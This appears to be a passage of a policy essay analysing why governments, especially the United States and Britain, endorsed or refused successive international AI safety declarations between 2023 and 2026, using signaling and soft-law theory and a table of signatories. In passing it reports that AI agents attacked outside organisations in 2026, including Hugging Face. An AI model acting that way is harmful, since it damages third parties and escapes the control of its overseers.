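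The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China. Støre had wanted to use it too, because he thought the G7 and G20 could be more focused than the UN. But the G20 works by consensus. Trump will still be president in November 2027 unless something unexpected happens, and his government endorsed the New Delhi text only after nearly everything about risk had been removed. Burnham may have to choose between a compact the United States will sign and one that places any requirements on American companies.

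The timetable is also a problem, and Burnham himself told the committee that the world couldn't wait for the summit. He promised some earlier steps: AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, Britain would open the institute's expertise to other countries, and he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The standards could be the most useful of these, because the Paris signatories agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities recognise. A British standard would give them something specific to comply with, at least in Britain.

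On 4 December, King Charles brought AI executives together for the second time in three months, after a first meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions between American and European leaders, published ten principles from the first meeting. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to the Associated Press, which does not report that any company or government signed them. Attending commits a company to even less than signing a nonbinding text. The principles mention "potential existential risks", a phrase that appears in neither of the autumn's two main government declarations.

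## Whether endorsements depended on political conditions

Between 2023 and 2026 the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed texts about safety, refused a broader text, and then endorsed one with less in it. An endorsement is contingent if it depends on political conditions, such as who governs or what the text asks. A standing commitment is one that a government keeps even when its leader, the summit host or the news changes. Neither country has formally withdrawn from the Bletchley Declaration, so the only way to tell which kind of endorsement a government made is to check whether it keeps endorsing the same substance.

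The claim that endorsements depended on political conditions is useful only if it specifies which conditions mattered and what evidence would count against them. Five conditions plausibly mattered: the party in power, the host's framing of the summit, what the text required, an ally's position, and recent incidents. A change of president and a change of wording together explain the American record fairly well, but no single condition explains what Britain did.

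### Why governments endorse texts that bind nobody

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much one person can learn from another's words when the speaker can say anything without penalty and the two want different things. In their standard example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a receiver who doesn't know it chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias.

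The sender can't credibly report the exact number, because she would be tempted to inflate it and the receiver would allow for that. But she can sometimes credibly say which range it falls in. With a bias of 0.1, she can use at most two ranges, below 0.3 and above it. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the range she reports, either 0.15 or 0.65. If the number is exactly 0.3, the sender would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 she prefers the lower action and above it the higher one, so she has no reason to lie. Once the bias reaches 0.25, her message carries no information.

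Endorsing a declaration is roughly this kind of message, with the hidden number being how seriously a government takes the dangers of frontier AI. Worried and unworried governments can both gain from appearing on a summit's list, so an endorsement is weak evidence of how worried a government is. A public refusal is more informative because it carries a risk, which for Britain was snubbing France, but it shows only that the government disliked something about signing. The comparison isn't exact, since Crawford and Sobel assumed that sending a false message doesn't itself harm the sender, whereas a government that ignores a declaration it endorsed may lose some of its reputation.

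In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained why governments often prefer weak commitments. They compared agreements by how strongly they oblige states, how precise they are, and how much authority states delegate to others to interpret and apply them. Soft law is weak in at least one of these respects. It is easier to negotiate, suits problems that nobody yet understands well, and lets governments keep more sovereignty, which they are especially reluctant to give up by delegating.

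The Bletchley Declaration is weak on precision, legal obligation and delegation of authority. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is more precise, but it creates no legal duty and delegates no authority. In the September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, leaders did ask states to consider delegating authority to an international institution.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a good record of compliance can mislead. They thought states comply with most treaties largely because most treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. They called the extent of what an agreement requires beyond that its depth. Deep agreements need more enforcement because they give states more reason to cheat. A long list of endorsers can mislead in the same way. The New Delhi Declaration's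 92 endorsements from governments and organisations would be impressive only if the text had changed what some of them did.

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied when new leaders break military alliances made by their predecessors. Non-democracies were more likely to violate an alliance after power passed to a leader who relied on different groups in society for support. In democracies, a change of leader made little difference, which the researchers linked to the limits that democratic institutions place on new leaders.

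Nonbinding declarations have few such limits. An American president can make one without Senate approval, as Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway explain, and the next president can also drop it without that approval. A change of president should therefore affect a summit declaration more than an alliance.

### A rule for signing

Most of this fits the rule that a government signs when the benefit of being listed outweighs the harm the text could do to its agenda. Signing can earn the host's goodwill, place the government alongside its allies, and reassure voters after something has gone wrong. The text can do harm if it contradicts the government's own policy or contains words that critics and other states might later quote against it.

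The rule is based on the assumption that governments make the decisions, although companies and campaigners also attend the summits. Natorski (2025) supports this assumption in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He finds that states still make the decisive choices on soft-law commitments about AI, from setting the agenda to carrying them out, even where the line between states and other participants looks blurred.

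The numbers in the table below are invented. They describe one imaginary government facing three texts and do not estimate any real government's interests.

| Invented scores | First text | Second text | Third text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: goodwill of the host | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Benefit: company of a close ally | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total benefit | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Cost: language on AI risk | 3 | 1 | 0 |
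| Cost: other unwelcome subjects | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total cost | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Benefit minus cost | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Decision | Sign | Refuse | Sign |

The government signs the first text, refuses the second and signs the third without changing its view of AI. It is most comfortable signing the third, which contains nothing about risk, so signing again need not mean that it has returned to its earlier commitment.

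Either of two small changes would have reversed the refusal. If the ally had signed the second text, the benefits would have outweighed the drawbacks 5 to 4. If the host had instead cut the unwelcome subjects from 3 to 1, the benefits would have outweighed the drawbacks 3 to 2. Somebody who saw only the refusal therefore couldn't tell whether the ally or the wording had caused it.

A new leader could also change which texts a government signs. If he objected to language on risk twice as strongly as his predecessor, the cost of the first text would rise to 7 and he would refuse it. He would also refuse the second text but still sign the third.

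Past decisions can't prove the rule right, because anyone can choose scores afterwards to fit whatever a government did. The rule helps distinguish the rival explanations, because each changes a different row.

### Who endorsed what

The table below follows the 29 original endorsers of the Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU) through five later texts and groups those with identical records. It omits the Seoul Declaration because only a small group of leaders had the chance to adopt it. The first four columns use lists from the UK Government, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs. The Call column uses its first signatories, most of whom appear in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026),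 and the last column uses the Dutch government's list. A dash means only that the name is not on the list.

| Bletchley endorsers | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris Statement, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 | Call for Control, Sept 2026 | Paris Declaration, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, Spain, UAE, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
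| France, Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Chile, India, Indonesia, Italy, Rwanda, South Korea, Switzerland, Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Ireland | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Brazil, China | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Türkiye | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| United Kingdom | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, United States | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
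| **Total of the 29** | **26** | **23** | **27** | **11** | **5** |
| **All governments and organisations listed** | **28** | **60** | **92** | **21** | **9** |

Nineteen of the 29 endorsed all four summit texts in the table, from Bletchley to New Delhi. They signed when the text included the word "catastrophic" and continued to sign after even the word "safety" had been dropped. This could mean they were loyal to the summits or would sign almost anything a host proposed. It does not show a standing commitment to frontier safety, because two of the four texts contained so little about it.

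Only two dashes in the Paris column, those for the United States and Britain, clearly stand for refusals. Both countries sent delegations, and reporters asked both governments why they were not on the list. Britain gave reasons. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* noted that the United States gave no official reason. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye do not seem to have given any explanation.

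Unexplained absences from the list of signatories were common in Paris. About 100 countries took part and 58 signed, according to MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025), so roughly four in ten did not sign. That list wasn't final. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée thought more countries might sign in the following hours, and Climate Action's version lists three more signatories. Those three may include some of the four unexplained absentees.

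Nigeria's missing endorsement in New Delhi looks more like an absence than a refusal. A footnote in the Élysée's version of the Paris Statement lists Nigeria among the nine founding members of the public-interest AI platform, so it was hardly opposed to wider access, which made up most of India's agenda. India also kept its list open after the summit, so governments still had time to join.

The totals overstate the number of separate decisions. On 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, the member states finished voting on whether the EU should endorse the text. All delegations voted in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). A government that had just backed the EU's endorsement would have looked odd refusing its own. The EU and its members account for seven of the 29 Bletchley endorsers. Of the other 22, 16 signed in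 Paris. The member states didn't always act as a bloc, however. Eight of them were among the first to sign the Call in September 2026, but France and Italy were not.

### The party in power

Joe Biden's administration endorsed every summit text it was offered. Donald Trump's endorsed only the New Delhi text out of the four later ones in the table. This change fits Leeds and colleagues' argument about leaders with different supporters, in a case where democratic institutions did not protect earlier commitments. Trump had campaigned against policies in Biden's executive order on AI, and he did not need Congress to change the US position abroad.

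A change of party can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same administration refused to sign in Paris but signed a declaration a year later. The new president changed which wording was politically difficult to accept, and his government signed once that wording was gone.

The British record is a more serious problem for this explanation. Labour was in power throughout, under two prime ministers, but Britain refused the Paris Statement, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, stayed out of the Call at its launch, and signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026. A change of leader can't explain the difference between the first two decisions, because Keir Starmer was in office for both.

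Other countries kept endorsing the texts after a change of leader. Germany endorsed the Paris Statement under a Social Democratic chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the New Delhi Declaration under a Christian Democrat, Friedrich Merz, who also signed the Call, as Hindustan Times reported. South Korea moved from a conservative to a liberal president between the Seoul and New Delhi summits and endorsed both texts. Canada and the Netherlands both changed prime minister in those three years and are on every list in the table. The New Delhi Declaration was easy to sign, so endorsing it is very weak evidence that a country's support survived a change of leader. Merz's signature on the Call is better evidence, because its signatories asked for much more.

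The United States and Britain refused to endorse the Paris Statement, but Canada, Japan, Australia and every EU member endorsed it. A general loss of support for multilateral cooperation among rich countries therefore doesn't explain the two refusals, though Trump's election may have been part of such a trend. Natorski cites an argument that this support has eroded in advanced economies as their losses from global trade have accumulated.

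### The host's framing

France is the best comparison because Emmanuel Macron was president throughout. In February 2025 he hosted a summit about action and investment that gave safety one short paragraph. In November 2026 he hosted a meeting whose declaration was about testing models, reporting incidents and shutting systems down. France's hopes for its own AI companies had not changed either, so a host's agenda is evidently not fixed by the country or its leader.

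The host had a great deal of influence over what governments were asked to sign, but it is less clear that the host's framing of the summit affected whether they signed. The wording of the texts fits the American decisions better. JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety, and France had moved the summit in that direction. If framing had been decisive, the Trump administration should have been more willing to sign in Paris than the Biden administration had been at Bletchley. Instead it refused because of something in the text, even though it partly shared the agenda. A year later the host was promoting inclusivity, and the administration signed a text that left the word out.

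Before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the series depended heavily on its hosts. They wrote that the first two hosts knew a lot about the safety of advanced AI and that later ones might know less. They also warned that adding subjects such as the future of work, as France was doing, could draw the summits into wider social and regulatory debates and make cooperation harder.

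One proposal would split each summit into two tracks. The countries with the most capable AI would set the agenda for the first track, on governing advanced AI, and the leading companies would take part, perhaps only as observers. The host would set the agenda for the second, on using AI in the public interest. Three consecutive hosts would coordinate their plans, an arrangement known as a troika, and a small permanent staff would keep the records between summits.

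Under the proposal by Velasco and colleagues, the troika for the Paris summit would have been South Korea, France and India. South Korea had just overseen the ministers' work on risk thresholds and might have asked France to continue it. But each host would have kept the final say over its own summit's results, so France could still have dropped the subject. The proposal would have protected the agenda less from the US government's preferences than from a host's, because a first track led by the countries with the most capable AI would have given more influence to the United States, whose government was about to lose interest in safety declarations.

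### The demands of the text

None of these texts is legally binding, so "demands" here includes the positions a government appears to accept by signing. For the United States, a text's demands are the best-supported condition for endorsement. The same administration refused the Paris Statement, which included the UN, sustainability and inclusivity, and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which included none of them.

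India's negotiators seem to have softened the New Delhi declaration partly so that the United States would sign it. If so, the American position influenced the wording as well as being influenced by it. In that case, the declaration shows that the United States would sign a text without terms such as "inclusivity", but not how many of those terms it would have accepted. It might have accepted "inclusivity" if India had insisted.

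Texts with more content had fewer endorsers. The New Delhi Declaration, which has the least content of the six, has 92, while the Call began with 21 and the Dutch list for the Paris Declaration of November 2026 has nine. Downs and colleagues would have expected this pattern, but invitations explain some of it. Macron's meeting that month was small, while India admitted almost everyone and kept collecting names after the summit.

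Reporters sometimes made a text sound more demanding than it was. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report, described the Call as urging binding safety measures. Leaders did ask for mandatory tests, but they did not commit to introducing any. A cautious government might still have declined to sign because of how the press and others would describe its signature.

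Britain's stated objections to the Paris Statement were, in effect, that it required too little. That is consistent with Britain signing the Paris Declaration of November 2026, in which the signatories dealt with security threats in detail, but not with it endorsing the even weaker text in New Delhi.

Britain also did not object to international commitments on AI in general. By 11 February 2025, the day it declined to sign in Paris, it was among 13 signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that binds a state once ratified. The United States and Israel were too, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Canada and Japan signed on the margins of the Paris summit. Britain's Labour government had signed the treaty in September 2024, a little over five months before it refused to sign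 the Paris text, which could never become binding. Signing a treaty without ratifying it commits a state to little, however, and Britain had still not ratified this one in June 2026.

Türkiye's endorsements varied even though Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was president throughout. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the Call, which all dealt with the dangers of frontier AI. It is missing from the Paris Statement and the New Delhi Declaration, which mostly did not. This pattern would fit a government that cared about frontier safety but had no interest in general texts about AI, or one that missed some meetings. Türkiye has not given the first reason, and it isn't on the Dutch list for November 2026 either.

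### An ally's position

Britain and the United States made the same choice on five of the six texts, but this is not strong evidence that Britain followed its ally. Eight other Bletchley countries, including Chile, India and Switzerland, also matched the United States on five. Most governments endorsed most of the summit texts and neither of the autumn ones, so two governments could easily match on most texts without one following the other.

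Britain stands out because, like the United States, it stayed off the list in Paris in February 2025, when only six of the 29 did so. Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia also stayed off. All three are security partners of the United States, and their records match the American one on every text in the table. None of the three had changed its leader since Bletchley, so a new government can't explain why they are missing from one list and present on the next.

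Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed in Paris even though the United States did not, and all four depend on it for their security at least as much as Britain does. If the US position influenced its allies, it influenced only some of them. The three governments have not explained their absence, so it could equally be a coincidence.

The evidence that politics influenced Britain's decision goes beyond the lists of signatories. Notably, ministers reportedly postponed an AI bill to stay in line with Washington. The Independent reported that Downing Street denied the refusal to sign in Paris was about the United States. Starmer's spokesperson also said on the day of the refusal that discussions were ongoing, according to Pineau and colleagues, which suggests that the decision may not have been quite final.

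The American position was not always decisive. Britain signed in November 2026 even though the United States, whose treasury secretary took part in Macron's meeting, did not. Britain may not have been among the first to sign, though. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, named only six countries whose leaders had signed on 9 November, and Britain was not among them. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published the same day, relates what Andy Burnham told the other leaders but mentions no signature. The Dutch list nevertheless dates Britain's signature to 9 November. Ministers may have decided late, or chosen not to draw attention to the signature before Burnham's own plans for the G20.

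By November 2026, Britain had a new prime minister, AI agents had attacked outside organisations, and the text was stronger on security. Any of these changes could have made signing worth the discomfort of doing so without the United States, so Britain's decision to sign is not a clean test of its independence.

### Recent incidents

The leaders who signed the Call cited the summer's incidents. A few days before the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable. In February 2025 he would have had no comparable attack to cite. The incidents are also the most obvious explanation for the change in Macron's agenda between his two meetings, although warnings from the heads of AI companies may have contributed.

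But the incidents affected governments differently. Fourteen of the 29 Bletchley endorsers signed at least one of the two autumn texts. The United States signed neither, although American companies had built the agents and one of the victims, Hugging Face, was also American. It responded with a domestic accord and talks with China. The incidents made AI safety harder to ignore, but each government still chose a response that suited its policy.

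Governments also do not need an incident to endorse a safety declaration. They endorsed the Bletchley text in 2023 because of what future models might do. No event in early 2025 showed that frontier AI was safer than they had thought, so incidents do little to explain the refusals in Paris. At most, the lack of an attack made it easier to change the subject.

### What outlived the change of mood

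Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the endorsements were a formality and that the summits mattered because of what they led to. Velasco and colleagues give the best version of this argument. The group of thirty includes Yoshua Bengio, two people from Google DeepMind and Duncan Snidal, who also wrote about soft law with Abbott. They credit the first two summits with helping to establish national safety institutes, commissioning the international scientific report and obtaining safety commitments from companies in several parts of the world.

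They also explain how nonbinding meetings could have such effects. In Seoul, companies promised to present their safety frameworks at the next summit, in Paris, which gave them a deadline. Attention from presidents and prime ministers strengthened the position of safety staff inside AI companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also built on the summits' work. That code accompanies the EU's AI Act, which is binding, so a voluntary promise helped shape how companies can comply with the law.

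Much of this outlasted the change in political mood. In 2026 AISI and CAISI were still testing models, Bengio presented a new edition of his report, and the signatories of that November's Paris Declaration cited the commitments companies had made in Seoul. This record partly supports Abbott and Snidal's view that soft law could be a step towards something firmer.

However, Velasco and colleagues wrote before Trump's government had made most of its changes, so they could list what the summits had achieved but not test whether those achievements would last. Several of them work in organisations that had helped with the summits or had an interest in their continuing, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop that informed the paper. It's also uncertain how much the declarations themselves contributed. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time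 of the Bletchley summit, but either could have founded one without asking 27 other countries to endorse a text.

The institutes also depended on political conditions. Ministers narrowed AISI's remit with an announcement, and the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The institutes survived better than the language of the declarations because they had staff, budgets and people who could test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, which ministers wanted. Being useful to whoever was in power seems to have kept them going, but it does not bind governments as a commitment would. Companies set their own thresholds and can change them.

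### Too few cases

The United States and Britain each decided whether to endorse each of the six texts in the table, making twelve decisions in all. Five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, so most never occurred. The decisions were also not independent, because the two governments consulted each other and the same ministers made several of them.

The conditions also tended to change together. Between Seoul and Paris, the United States elected a new president, Britain elected a new governing party, and the summit moved to a new host with a new agenda and a very different text. A Biden administration might have signed the Paris Statement, as it had signed a Seoul text that ranked inclusivity equally with safety. It might also have objected that the Paris text was weak on safety, as did some of the people who wanted governments to refuse it.

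In each comparison where one condition stayed the same, others changed. Britain had the same prime minister in Paris and New Delhi, but the host, the text and the American position all changed. Trump's administration also had to decide on both texts, but by the second it had settled its policy and wanted an agreement with India. Macron hosted both Paris meetings, but in the 21 months between them AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

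Even these few cases rule out some explanations. Which party governed can't alone explain Britain's decisions, and a general American dislike of declarations can't explain the American decision in New Delhi. Britain's stated reason, concern about weak language on security, can't explain its decisions in both Paris and New Delhi. The remaining explanation for the United States is that its new government objected to particular words. For Britain, a combination of the American position and relations with the host fits best, at least until the incidents of 2026 changed what a British government had to gain from signing.

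The governments' papers could settle more of this, particularly the amendments American and British negotiators requested before the Paris summit and France's replies. A fairer test would compare how different governments of the same country respond to the same text. The Call could provide one, since Hindustan Times reported that it remained open for endorsement, as did the Paris Declaration of November 2026. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, so a government can sign an old text when its circumstances change.
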